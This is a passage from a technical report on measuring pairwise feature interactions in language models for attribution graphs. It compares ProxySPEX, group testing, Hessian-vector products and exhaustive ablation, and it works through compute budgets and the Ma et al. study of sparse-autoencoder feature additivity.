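Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by using the fact that when a set of features has a large coefficient, the sets formed by leaving out one feature usually do too. In 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, on average more than 80% of these smaller sets were also among the sets with the largest coefficients.

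Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form itself. In the example above, the pair's coefficient of 1 comes with coefficients of −1 for features 3 and 6. Redundant features, as in the earlier example $a + b - ab$, also have clear single-feature coefficients, because each feature's partner is missing from half the runs.

ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy as follows:

1. Run the model on random masks that keep each input with probability one half.
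2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree divides the runs by whether they kept one chosen input, then divides each part again by another. Boosting adds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves predictions, fit their values again by regression.

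The conversion works upwards from the leaves of each tree. At a split on feature $i$, let $A_T$ be the coefficient for a set of features $T$ in the branch where $i$ is removed, and $B_T$ the coefficient in the branch where $i$ is kept. The combined coefficient for $T$ is $(A_T + B_T)/2$, and the one for $T$ together with $i$ is $(A_T - B_T)/2$.

A tree for $4x_3x_6$ might split on feature 3 first. The branch without feature 3 always gives 0. The branch with it splits on feature 6 into 0 and 4, so its constant is 2 and its coefficient for feature 6 is −2. Combining the two branches gives coefficients of 1 for the empty set, −1 for each feature and (0 + 2)/2 = 1 for the pair, as before.

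On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell by less, about threefold and fivefold, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets with 60 to 512 inputs, ProxySPEX explained the outputs about 15 to 25% better than a LASSO without interaction terms. About 200 coefficients preserved nearly all of the accuracy on the two tasks that Butler and colleagues examined.

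As a rule of thumb, Butler and colleagues used $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$ masks, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. This number grows faster with $n$ than the number SPEX requires, so the tenfold saving may not carry over to thousands of features. For 5,000 features, the rule gives 123,000 to 492,000 runs. Fewer might be enough, since they also searched for interactions among 50,000 training images with only 300,000 trained models, or $\alpha = 0.38$. They show plausible pairs from that search, such as near-duplicate images, but don't report an accuracy score for it.

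Trees have trouble capturing features that affect the output only in combination. If the output is high when exactly one of two features is present, splitting on either feature alone doesn't reduce the error, so the fitting procedure doesn't favor either split. In a simulation with ten large terms of five features each and no smaller terms, the trees performed poorly.

Some older screening methods make a stricter assumption. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026), for example, allows a pair to interact only if each feature also has an effect alone. In the earlier function $3ab - ac + b^2$, this rule would exclude both interacting pairs because feature $a$ has no effect alone. A tree could still find them by splitting on $b$ first.

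### Subsets of attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ablated 5,000 random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history under each ablation. Each ablation took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 processor, so all 5,000 took roughly two and a half hours. They did this separately for early, middle and late layers.

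They then used the fitted model to choose which heads to keep. On 111 other questions, the pruned models answered more accurately than models pruned using only single terms. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of the same-layer effect could come from the procedure, because removing some heads in a layer scales up the rest.

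Ablating all 4,560 pairs of these heads directly would have taken 4,657 runs, slightly fewer than the 5,000 random subsets. But each question accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, so removing a single pair would often cause no measurable change. Random subsets remove about half of the heads and so produce larger changes, which makes them useful when the output is coarse.

A simpler model can be enough for finding important components. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) fit only single terms and treat interactions as noise. With 300 ablations, they searched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for those needed in mathematics. Removing the five heads they found lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 41.1 percentage points. ProxySPEX used 500 ablations on 96 heads, and removing the five heads it found lowered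 accuracy by 41.9 points. Those 500 ablations are only a tenth of the number Butler and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show that interactions are unimportant.

Bair and colleagues also got better results by balancing the masks so that each head is absent from about the same number of runs. On the maths task, they used 100 balanced masks to find heads whose removal lowered the score by 48.4 points, compared with 39.5 points using 200 purely random masks. Balancing should also help with pairs, where the number of runs that lack both features varies even more.

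*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP, a score that averages a feature's effect over subsets of features, to sparse autoencoder features in a sentiment task. It compares these scores with ablation and steering, but only for single features, not pairs.

### Group testing

The methods so far use masks chosen in advance. Group testing instead chooses each test based on the last result. It began with pooled blood tests, where one negative result clears everyone in the pool. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (2020) uses group testing to find the causes of software failures. It explains that repeated halving finds $D$ faulty items among $N$ in at most about $D \log_2 N$ tests.

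For interactions, the test applies the four-output formula to two groups of features, removing each group as a unit. If the result is zero, the investigator discards all pairs between the groups. Otherwise, the investigator splits one group in half and tests each half against the other group. *An Enhanced Differential Grouping Method for Large-Scale Overlapping Problems* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach in optimisation, where it is used to divide a problem with thousands of variables into independent parts. An established recursive version needs on the order of $N \log N$ tests, compared with $N^2$ for testing every pair. If each of 5,000 features had one partner, finding the partners would take about 13 halvings per feature, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000 tests in total.

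The test fails when interactions of opposite sign cancel. In the function $3ab - ac + b^2$, with the activations used earlier, $a$ has an interaction of 6 with $b$ and −6 with $c$. Testing $a$ against $b$ and $c$ together gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so the procedure discards both pairs at the first step.

Kim (2012), in *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search*, addresses this by testing a random half of the group instead of the whole. If the group contains at least one nonzero value, the random half has a nonzero total at least half the time. For $b$ and $c$, the four possible selections give totals of 0, 6, −6 and 0. Ten independent selections would miss the interactions less than once in 1,000 attempts.

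This guarantee requires all other interactions to be exactly zero, which is unlikely in a language model. A thousand interactions of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, enough to hide a single interaction of 0.1. The investigator therefore needs a threshold. Tian and colleagues report that fixed thresholds often gave poor groupings even in optimisation problems, where the only noise is rounding error. Interactions among three or more features also enter the group total. Group testing works best when a few interactions are much larger than all the others combined.

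*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas et al., 2024), a forerunner of SPEX, uses group testing to design all the masks in advance. It represents the output with terms that count only when all their features are present. In theory, finding $K$ such terms of at most $t$ features each requires a number of runs proportional to $K t \log n$. However, the SPEX paper reports that the method fails in practice because these terms amplify noise. The Fourier terms don't have this problem.

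### Comparison with Hessian-vector products

The next table compares the number of forward passes for one output. It counts each Hessian-vector product as 4 to 15 passes, which covers the estimates given earlier.

| Features | All pairs ablated | SPEX | ProxySPEX | Hessian-vector products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,101 | 31,488 | 3,100–12,200 | 800–3,000 |
| 700 | 245,351 | 39,168 | 13,200–52,900 | 2,800–10,500 |
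| 5,000 | 12,502,501 | 50,688 | 123,000–492,000 | 20,000–75,000 |

The SPEX and ProxySPEX figures use the settings from their respective papers, neither of which tested dictionary features. Hessian-vector products usually take the least compute for a single output, but the order changes for many outputs. With 700 targets, separate Hessian-vector products would take at least 1.96 million passes, while the same 39,168 SPEX runs would cover all of them.

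Subset ablation also detects interactions that arise at a threshold, such as the one in $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1.5)$, which second derivatives miss.

But a random mask puts the model in a state far from the one the intact prompt produces. A mask that keeps each of 700 features with probability one half nearly always keeps between 310 and 390 of them. Bair and colleagues found two heads in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B for which removing either one lowered accuracy in mathematics by about 81 points. If masks kept each head with probability one half, three quarters of them would remove at least one of these two, and an investigator would learn little from those runs about how the model does mathematics. Leaving such components in place in every run avoids this problem.

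Averaging over these states can also shrink an interaction. Suppose an output of 1 requires ten features at once. On the intact prompt, every pair of them has an interaction of 1. In random subsets, the other eight features are all present only once in 256 runs, so the average interaction is 0.004. In principle, the Fourier coefficients still contain the value at the intact prompt:

$$I_{ij} = 4\sum_{T \supseteq \{i,j\}} (-1)^{|T|}\, c_T$$

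But the sum includes every larger set that contains the pair, and the fitted model will omit many of these sets or estimate them poorly.

Removing fewer features in each run keeps the model closer to the intact prompt. If each feature has a 5% chance of removal, the other eight features in the example are all present in 66% of runs. But both features of a given pair are then removed in only 25 of 10,000 runs, compared with 2,500 at a removal rate of one half, so the estimates are much noisier. SPEX's masks fix the rate at one half, while a LASSO or boosted trees can be fit to runs at any rate. Whatever the rate, the final values for the pairs with the largest estimated interactions should come from ablating both features together on the intact prompt.

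## Adding pair terms to the graph, with a worked budget

An interaction involves two sources and a target, but an edge in an attribution graph joins only two nodes. The investigator can split the interaction between the two source edges, add a node for the pair, or draw an edge with two sources. In each case, the contributions to a target should still add up to its value, as they do in the first-order graph. Adding interactions to the existing edges without adjusting those edges usually breaks this rule, because they may already include part of the interactions.

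### What the existing edges already contain

Take the product of two features that both equal 1, so the output and the interaction are also 1. The entry needed for the pair depends on what the single edges measure:

| Single edges measure | First edge | Second edge | Sum | Pair entry for a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Loss from ablating the feature alone | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
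| Effect of the feature when its partner is absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Gradient averaged along a path from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Only the third kind of edge allows the investigator to add the interaction as it stands. Write $L_i$ for the loss from ablating feature $i$ alone. For two features,

$$F - F(\text{without both}) = L_i + L_j - I_{ij}$$

This is exact, and the losses already include the self terms. With gradient edges, the investigator also has to subtract half of each self term, and the result is only a second-order estimate.

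The last row is the easiest to get wrong because its edges already add up. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), a study of graph neural networks that predict circuits, notes that path-averaged gradients can include curvature but spread it over single-edge scores. Janizek and colleagues subtract a feature's pair values from its score and treat the rest as its main effect. For the product, this gives 0.25 for each feature and 0.5 for the pair.

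Adding interactions to a frozen graph can also count the same effect twice. Suppose feature $q$ makes an attention head attend to a position, feature $v$ supplies the information found there, and the target's preactivation is $qv = 1$. With attention frozen, the edge from $v$ is 1 and $q$ has no edge, so the edges sum to the correct value. Ablation with attention free to change gives an interaction of 1, and adding it would raise the total to 2. The safest approach is to leave the frozen edges unchanged and store the interactions separately, together with the single-ablation losses from the same runs.

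### Three ways to draw a pair

**Splitting the term equally** keeps the graph in its usual form. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) uses this method for SHAP interaction values, giving half of each interaction to each feature. With gradients, the edge from feature $i$ becomes

$$g_i - \tfrac12 \sum_j P_{ij}$$

where the sum includes the self term. One Hessian-vector product with a vector of ones gives this correction for every feature. This is the shortcut from *When Attribution Patching Lies* discussed earlier, and an equal split is a correct use for it. The edges then add up to the second-order estimate of the loss from removing all the features.

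The drawback is that the pair disappears. These three functions have the same edges after an equal split, again with both features equal to 1:

| Output | Edges after an equal split | Edges with partner absent | Separate pair entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | +1 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| $a+b-ab$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | −1 |

**Adding a node for the pair** keeps the functions distinct. The pair node has one edge to the target, which carries the pair entry, and a link from each source. The links show only which features belong to the pair, since their values have no natural sum. To include pair nodes in the usual influence ranking, the investigator can give each link half of the node's influence. The method works with ordinary graph software, but 500 pairs would add 500 nodes.

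**An edge with two sources** uses the same arithmetic as a pair node but doesn't add a node to the graph. It is the clearest way to store the result, with each edge recorded as two sources, a target and a value. Most software can't draw such an edge or trace influence through it, so a practical compromise is to store two-source edges and convert the largest ones to pair nodes for display.

With more than two features, a feature's effect "when its partner is absent" depends on which partner is missing. Interactions measured at the intact prompt therefore belong with single-ablation losses:

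$$F - F(\text{without all}) = \sum_i L_i - \sum_{i<j} I_{ij} + R$$

The remainder $R$ contains the effects that need three or more features. For the product $abc$ with all features equal to 1, the losses sum to 3 and the pairwise interactions also sum to 3, so $R$ is 1. Once the investigator has measured every pair, measuring $R$ takes one extra run with all the features removed. If the investigator has measured only the candidate pairs, $R$ also includes the interactions of the unmeasured pairs.

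Other measures avoid a remainder by spreading these larger effects over the pairs, with mixed results. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the function $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + c\,x_1x_2x_3$, in which each feature adds 1 on its own. Their Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. The older Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$. Main effects found by subtraction, as in an equal split, are then $1 - c/6$, which is negative when $c$ exceeds 6. (The paper prints $1 - c/3$, but with that value the parts don't add up to the output.)

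### Reading the sign

The sign of an interaction has to be interpreted alongside the signs of the single effects. When both features raise the output, a positive interaction suggests that the output requires both together, and a negative one suggests redundancy. The interpretation reverses when both features lower the output. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that when the predicted price was below average, the single effects were negative and the interactions positive, even though the features were still substitutes.

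Even then, different mechanisms can give the same value. A positive interaction may come from a conjunction or a chain, and a negative one may come from redundancy or from gating, where one feature switches off the other's effect. In the table below, OR gives 1 if either feature is on, and AND gives 1 only if both are.

| Case | Original values | First replaced | Second replaced | Both replaced | Interaction |
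|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on, each replaced by 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND, second off, replacements 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The second case can't arise with a zero baseline, because an inactive feature stays at zero. It can arise when replacements come from a counterfactual prompt. In tests on models for tabular data, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* found that interaction values alone never distinguished substitution from gating. Labels that also used the effect of the remaining features identified the two mechanisms with 0.74 to 0.76 accuracy. The four outputs for a pair contain this information, so the investigator should keep all four.

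Which inputs an experiment finds also depends on its direction. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares removing components from a clean run with restoring them in a corrupted run. Removal finds all the inputs to an AND but can miss inputs to an OR, and restoration does the reverse. The paper therefore labels an edge as part of an AND if only removal finds it, part of an OR if only restoration finds it, and additive if both do. If the two searches use mismatched thresholds, some additive edges get the wrong label.

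"Redundancy" can also refer to a different pattern in published work. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an earlier test of 20 feature pairs from shared biological pathways. For every pair, the joint ablation had a smaller effect than the sum of the two separate effects, which the paper interprets as redundancy. For losses in a single output, this pattern is a positive interaction, whereas backups produce a negative one. The study measured changes in many downstream features, so "redundancy" may only mean that the two ablations affected the same ones.

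### How Neuronpedia displays query and key pairs

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs, already displays one kind of pair. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in April, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, that the site could generate graphs with attention features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed the method, which replaces attention layers with sparse attention features and MLPs with transcoders.

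In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, triangles represent attention features and circles represent transcoder features. When a user selects a triangle, a side panel lists the query features, key features and query-key pairs that contribute most to where that feature attends. The pairs are not drawn as edges.

The file format has the same separation. According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*, each link has one source, one target and one weight. The attention node's record contains the query-key pairs, each with a query feature, a key feature and a value. A separate list names the contributors that pruning removed from the graph, so the panel can still label them.

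These lists are not meant to be added together. If a query feature's single value is its total over all key features, as the file's term "marginal" suggests, it already includes that feature's pairs. In the earlier "Aunt Mary" example, the pair terms of 3 and 2 add to the score of 5. Adding the query feature totals and the key feature totals to these pair terms would count the score three times and give 15. The file also keeps only the top pairs, so the pair list alone may not add to the full score.

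The same format could hold pairs that interact through MLPs, as an extra list on each target node. The published schema doesn't forbid extra fields, but the site probably wouldn't display them.

### A budget for one prompt

The prompt and results in this example are invented. The prompt has 3,000 active features, and the output is the difference between the scores of two possible answers. As before, each Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as 4 to 15 forward passes, and the model runs 100 forward passes a second.

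1. **Prune the features to 300.** Keep 225 by influence and 75 by the size of their Hessian rows, estimated from 50 products with random signs. This leaves 44,850 of the original 4,498,500 pairs.
2. **Compute every pair term** among these features, using one product per feature.
3. **Choose 500 candidate pairs.** Take the 350 largest pair terms and 150 pairs from the attention and threshold tests.
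4. **Measure the candidates.** This takes 500 joint ablations, 300 single ablations and one intact run. The threshold test can use the same single ablations.
5. **Check the discarded pairs.** Draw 1,000 at random from the other 44,350 and ablate each pair jointly, reusing the single ablations.

| Step | Runs | Equivalent forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate row sizes | 50 products | 200–750 |
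| Compute pair terms | 300 products | 1,200–4,500 |
| Measure candidates | 801 forward passes | 801 |
| Check discarded pairs | 1,000 forward passes | 1,000 |
| Total | | 3,201–7,051 |

The total takes 32 to 71 seconds, not counting the first-order graph itself.

Suppose the output is 8.0 with both features of a candidate pair, 6.5 without the first, 7.1 without the second and 6.3 with neither. Removing the first feature alone lowers the output by 1.5, and removing the second alone lowers it by 0.9. The interaction is 8.0 − 6.5 − 7.1 + 6.3 = 0.7. The stored entries are 1.5, 0.9 and −0.7, which add up to the joint loss of 1.7. Splitting the interaction equally between the two features would give edges of 1.15 and 0.55, with the same total.

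If none of the 1,000 discarded pairs tested has a strong interaction, we can be 95% confident that at most about 130 of all 44,350 discarded pairs do. This check doesn't cover the 4.45 million pairs that pruning the features removed. Testing 1,000 of those would take at most 3,000 more passes, or 30 seconds, because each pair needs one joint ablation and up to two new single ablations.

For a single prompt, the shortcuts may not be worth the trouble. Ablating all 44,850 pairs of the 300 features takes 45,151 forward passes, or seven and a half minutes, and leaves no discarded pairs to check. The savings matter more over 100 prompts, where exhaustive ablation would take 12.5 hours and the full procedure would take 53 minutes to two hours.

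### Measuring interactions on 50 target features

Computing first-order edges into 50 targets takes 50 backward passes. Computing the pair terms takes 300 products per target, or 15,000 in total. The number of joint ablations stays the same.

| Targets | Hessian-vector products | Equivalent forward passes | Ablating all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1,200–4,500 | 45,151 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 12,000–45,000 | 45,151 |
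| 50 | 15,000 | 60,000–225,000 | 45,151 |

For 50 targets, exhaustive ablation takes less compute than the products, unless many of the 300 features come too late in the model to affect the targets. If this rules out half of the source-target combinations, the products take as much compute as 30,000 to 112,500 passes, so either method could be faster. Ablation is still the better choice here because it measures the interactions themselves.

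The investigator should save each target's preactivation as well as its activation, to show whether an interaction arises at the target's own threshold. The results, about 2.2 million interactions, take up only 9 megabytes, but no one could read them all, so the graph might show only the 20 largest for each target.

### What to record

Neuronpedia's format has fields for the model, the exact tokens of the prompt, links to the dictionaries, the version of the graph software and the pruning thresholds. It also accepts custom settings. To make the interactions repeatable, the investigator should add:

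- the output or target, including whether a higher value is better;
- what replaced each ablated feature;
- whether attention, normalisation and downstream features could change, and in which layers;
- the numerical precision and the attention implementation;
- the identifiers and positions of all the features kept, with the rule that selected each one;
- the candidate pairs, the test that selected each one, and the random seeds;
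- all four outputs for every measured pair, including the randomly chosen ones.

A reader who has the four outputs can recalculate the interaction under a different sign convention, or switch from an equal split to a pair node, without rerunning the model.

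## How much shortcuts recover compared with joint ablation

The worked budget assumes that a few hundred candidate pairs include most of the strong interactions. Testing this requires a set of features small enough to ablate every pair. For 200 features, that takes 20,101 forward passes per prompt, or a little over three minutes at the assumed speed. Fifty prompts take less than three hours. An investigator can then compare any shortcut's results with the exhaustive ones.

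### Scoring a shortlist

This example uses invented numbers and four features, which form six pairs. The shortcut ranks the pairs by the size of their pair terms and keeps the top three.

| Pair | Interaction from joint ablation | Pair term | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | −1.5 | 0 | no |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.9 | yes |
| A and D | 0.5 | 0.6 | yes |
| B and C | 0.2 | −0.3 | yes |
| B and D | −0.1 | −0.1 | no |
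| C and D | 0 | 0.05 | no |

Recall is the share of the truly largest pairs that the shortcut keeps. Here it keeps two of the top three, so recall is 67%. The share of squared interaction gives more weight to the strongest pairs. The squared interactions sum to 3.55 over all six pairs and 1.29 over the kept pairs, so this share is 36%. The two scores differ because the shortcut missed the largest pair, whose pair term is zero, as in the earlier threshold and backup examples.

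The estimated sign also matches the measured sign for two out of three kept pairs. This matters if the estimated pair terms go into the graph. If the investigator ablates every kept pair jointly, the measured sign replaces the estimated one.

The last score is how well the results predict runs that weren't used in the measurement. The investigator removes a few features at random and predicts the loss by adding the losses from removing each one alone, then subtracting their pairwise interactions. If the run removes A, B and C, the true interactions total −0.3, but the kept pairs total 1.2, so the predicted loss is 1.5 too low. The test works best on small sets, because removing many features at once brings in effects that depend on three or more of them.

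A score's recall should also be compared with baselines. A random shortlist of 500 pairs out of 19,900 has an expected recall of 2.5%. A more demanding baseline ranks each pair by the product of its two single-ablation effects, which takes no extra passes. If this baseline does as well as the Hessian, the second derivatives don't improve the ranking.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a recall score of this kind for pairs of words in a prompt, on eight Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It ranks all pairs by interaction strength and reports what fraction of the human-annotated pairs appear in the top K%, for K up to 15. One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter suits a vegan guest. Annotations show which words a person would connect, but the model may not connect them, so joint ablation is the better reference where it is feasible.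 K also needs to be realistic, because the top 15% of 19,900 pairs is 2,985 pairs, far more than a typical shortlist.

If the test uses the 200 most influential features, it evaluates only the step from features to pairs. Using 100 influential features and 100 random ones that pruning discarded would also show whether pruning removed strong interactions.

### Why random pairs are a poor test of large sets

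For larger sets, ablating a random sample of pairs instead of all of them gives a poor estimate of a shortcut's recall if strong interactions are rare. For example, 2,000 features form 1,999,000 pairs. If 1,000 of those are strong interactions, a random sample of 10,000 pairs will contain about five of them. If the shortcut ranked four of those five highly, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would be 28% to 99%.

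Measuring the whole shortlist and sampling only from the remaining pairs can still leave the estimate of recall imprecise. Suppose a shortlist of 5,000 pairs contains 600 strong ones, and a random sample of 10,000 from the remaining 1,994,000 contains two. Scaling up the sample count gives an estimate of about 400 missed pairs and a recall of 60%. But a count of two is so small that the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 1,400, which puts recall between about 30% and 93%.

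A random sample of pairs is still useful for estimating the typical size of an interaction or showing that strong interactions are rare. But estimating a shortcut's recall to within a few percentage points requires hundreds of strong pairs identified by joint ablation, and therefore either a very large sample or a complete set of pairs.

### The comparison nobody has published

No published study appears to have scored a Hessian-based shortlist against exhaustive pair ablation over thousands of dictionary features. Several come close in one respect:

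- *H-Sets* uses second derivatives to shortlist interacting features, but the features are pixels in image classifiers. It starts from the pixel with the highest attribution in a region, keeps the partners whose Hessian entries exceed a threshold, and merges the pairs into larger sets.
- *When Attribution Patching Lies* computes Hessian-vector products on language models, but to correct single effects. It lists scaling the correction to sparse-autoencoder features as future work.
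- *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* measures pairs of transcoder features, but only between features near its cutoff and a few sampled partners.
- *Interactions between crosscoder features* compares its fast metric with the Shapley-Taylor index only for groups of contributions, not for individual pairs.

Even well-studied circuits often lack pairwise results to check new measurements against. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the original study of the year-comparison circuit in GPT-2 small did not ablate any components in combination, so there were no earlier pairwise results to compare with the new ones.

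The missing study would take a little over two days for ten prompts on hardware that runs 100 forward passes a second. Ablating all pairs of 2,000 features takes about 2 million passes, or 5.6 hours per prompt. The 2,000 Hessian-vector products to compare with them take as much compute as 8,000 to 30,000 passes, which adds at most five minutes per prompt. Larger models would take longer, but a study on a small one would already show how far the shortcuts can be trusted.

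Until someone runs it, the evidence comes from smaller sets and other kinds of component.

### Sixteen dictionary features at a time

The largest study of how dictionary features combine is by Ma and colleagues, from October 2026. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active sparse-autoencoder features at one layer and one token position. They then removed random subsets of these features by subtracting each removed feature's contribution from the model's internal vector. They left the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and ran the rest of the model as usual.

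Ma and colleagues used 384 subsets of features for each prompt, keeping each feature half the time. They fitted two models to 256 of these subsets and tested them on the other 128. One model had only single-feature terms, and the other also had a term for each of the 120 pairs. The main comparison covers six behaviours in each of three language models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), for a total of 18 settings. The behaviours were copying a name, subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, the "Mary and John" sentences and comparing numbers.

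Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual, is the share of the output's variance across subsets that the best model of a given order can't explain. The first-order residual, $\mathrm{SAR}_1$, is what remains after single-feature terms. Adding pair terms reduces it to $\mathrm{SAR}_2$, and the difference has a direct interpretation:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 - \mathrm{SAR}_2 = \frac{1}{16V}\sum_{i<j} \bar I_{ij}^{\,2}$$

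$V$ is the variance of the output, and $\bar I_{ij}$ is the interaction between features $i$ and $j$, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The sign convention is the same as in the rest of the report.

The median $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ values were between 0.015 and 0.082, so single-feature terms explained at least 92% of the variance in every setting. Pair terms accounted for about 28% to 87% of the remaining variance. The rank correlations in the table compare the predicted and actual outputs on the test subsets.

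| Setting | First-order residual | Share explained by pairs | Rank correlation, single terms | Rank correlation, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, comparing numbers | 0.021 | 0.28 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Mistral, agreement | 0.024 | 0.87 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| Mistral, "Mary and John" | 0.015 | 0.76 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Llama, facts | 0.077 | 0.69 | 0.967 | 0.993 |
| Llama, pronouns | 0.082 | 0.78 | 0.961 | 0.994 |

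Interactions can be large even when the first-order residual is small. Suppose two features each add 1 to the output, and having both adds another 1. The interaction then contributes as much as either feature alone, a third of the total output of 3. But if each feature is independently present half the time, the best additive model captures most of this effect by giving each feature a larger weight, which leaves a first-order residual of 0.053. Even for a pure product, where neither feature does anything alone, the residual is one third.

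Ma and colleagues found that adding pair terms raised the average rank correlation across all 18 settings from 0.978 to 0.996. Pair terms also reduced how often the model wrongly predicted whether removing a subset would raise or lower the output, from 9.0% to 5.1% on average. Using the model to choose the subset with the highest output would fall short of the best choice by 2.7% of the output's range with single terms alone, and by 0.5% with pair terms.

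The model with pair terms has 137 coefficients and the one without has 17, so the pair model might do better just because it is larger. To test this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random terms for groups of three. The pair model beat this equally large model in all 18 settings.

The 16 directions were also rotated at random within the space they span, keeping their sum fixed, to test whether the choice of dictionary matters. The original features had a lower first-order residual in every setting. The difference was large for agreement in Mistral (0.022 against 0.120) and almost zero for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066). Dictionary features therefore seem to interact less than arbitrary directions, which is encouraging for first-order graphs.

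This study shows that pair terms are useful, but it doesn't test a shortcut for finding them. Measuring every pair of the 16 features directly would have taken 137 runs (one intact, 16 single ablations and 120 joint ablations), fewer than the 256 used for fitting. Ma and colleagues also don't compare the fitted pair coefficients with joint ablations on the intact prompt. A model can predict new subsets well and still be wrong about individual pairs, especially weak ones.

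The choice of features also limits the results. All 16 are at the same layer and position, so none can affect another's activation, and they can't form chains like those in attribution graphs. Choosing features by activation also leaves out weakly active features and backup features that are inactive on the intact prompt.

### Sampling error hides part of what pairs explain

The published shares for pairs are probably too low, because fitting 137 coefficients to 256 runs leaves a lot of error in each coefficient, and this error adds to the residual on the test subsets. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise against treating the second-order residual as precise. Their figures are enough to estimate the size of the error.

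For least squares with $k$ coefficients and $m$ runs, a standard result says that the expected error on new runs is the true residual multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{k}{m-k-1}$$

The result assumes normally distributed inputs, which on-off masks are not. But Ma and colleagues repeated the fit with fewer subsets, and the formula matches what they found:

| Subsets used for fitting | Reported residual with pair terms | Factor from the formula | Implied true residual |
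|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.0307 | 7.23 | 0.0042 |
| 192 | 0.0152 | 3.54 | 0.0043 |
| 224 | 0.0110 | 2.59 | 0.0043 |
| 256 | 0.0092 | 2.16 | 0.0042 |

The implied residual is almost the same in every row, so more than half of the reported residual at 256 subsets is probably fitting error. Fitting error barely affects the model with single terms, which has only 17 coefficients. If the same correction holds in each setting, the share that pairs explain would rise from 0.28 to about 0.64 at the low end and from 0.87 to about 0.94 at the high end.

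The number of runs also affects which model looks better. Pair terms improved the ranking in nine of the 18 settings with 160 subsets, in 17 with 192, and in all 18 with 224 or more. An investigator who used too few runs could easily conclude that the pairs don't matter.

Rank correlations are more stable than residuals. Ma and colleagues drew five new sets of 384 subsets for 50 prompts in each of nine settings. For a typical prompt, the first-order residual varied by 14% between draws and the second-order residual by 18%, while both rank correlations varied by less than 0.4%. With 1,000 subsets for fitting, the factor would fall to 1.16, and the residuals would be much easier to interpret.

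### Earlier layers and larger sets

The main results come from fairly late layers. Interactions were stronger in earlier ones, where more of the model's computation still lies ahead:

| Setting | Early residual | Late residual | Early pair share | Late pair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, copying | 0.298 | 0.013 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3 4B, "Mary and John" | 0.226 | 0.073 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
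| Mistral-7B, facts | 0.266 | 0.055 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, copying | 0.200 | 0.256 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The first-order residual fell with depth in eight of nine such comparisons across the three main models, and the pair share rose in all nine. The randomly rotated directions showed the same fall in eight of nine, so the shorter remaining computation accounts for at least part of the trend. The change isn't always steady. For comparing numbers in Gemma, the pair share fell from 0.62 at layer 9 to 0.28 at layer 22, then rose to 0.86 at layer 29.

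An attribution graph includes features from every layer, so the late-layer figures are probably too optimistic for it. On the number-comparison task at layer 8 of Llama, single terms left 32% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairs reduced that to 10%. Some of that 10% is fitting error, but a graph with pair terms may also omit sizeable effects that require three or more early features.

Adding more features also raised the residual. In Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 features (15 pairs) to 20 features (190 pairs) increased it from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers, and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. We can't extrapolate this trend to a graph with hundreds of features, partly because the features added later are less active than the first ones.

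By contrast, when Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each feature's contribution, the first-order residual fell in eight of nine settings, as the second-order expansion described earlier predicts.

### Combining steering directions

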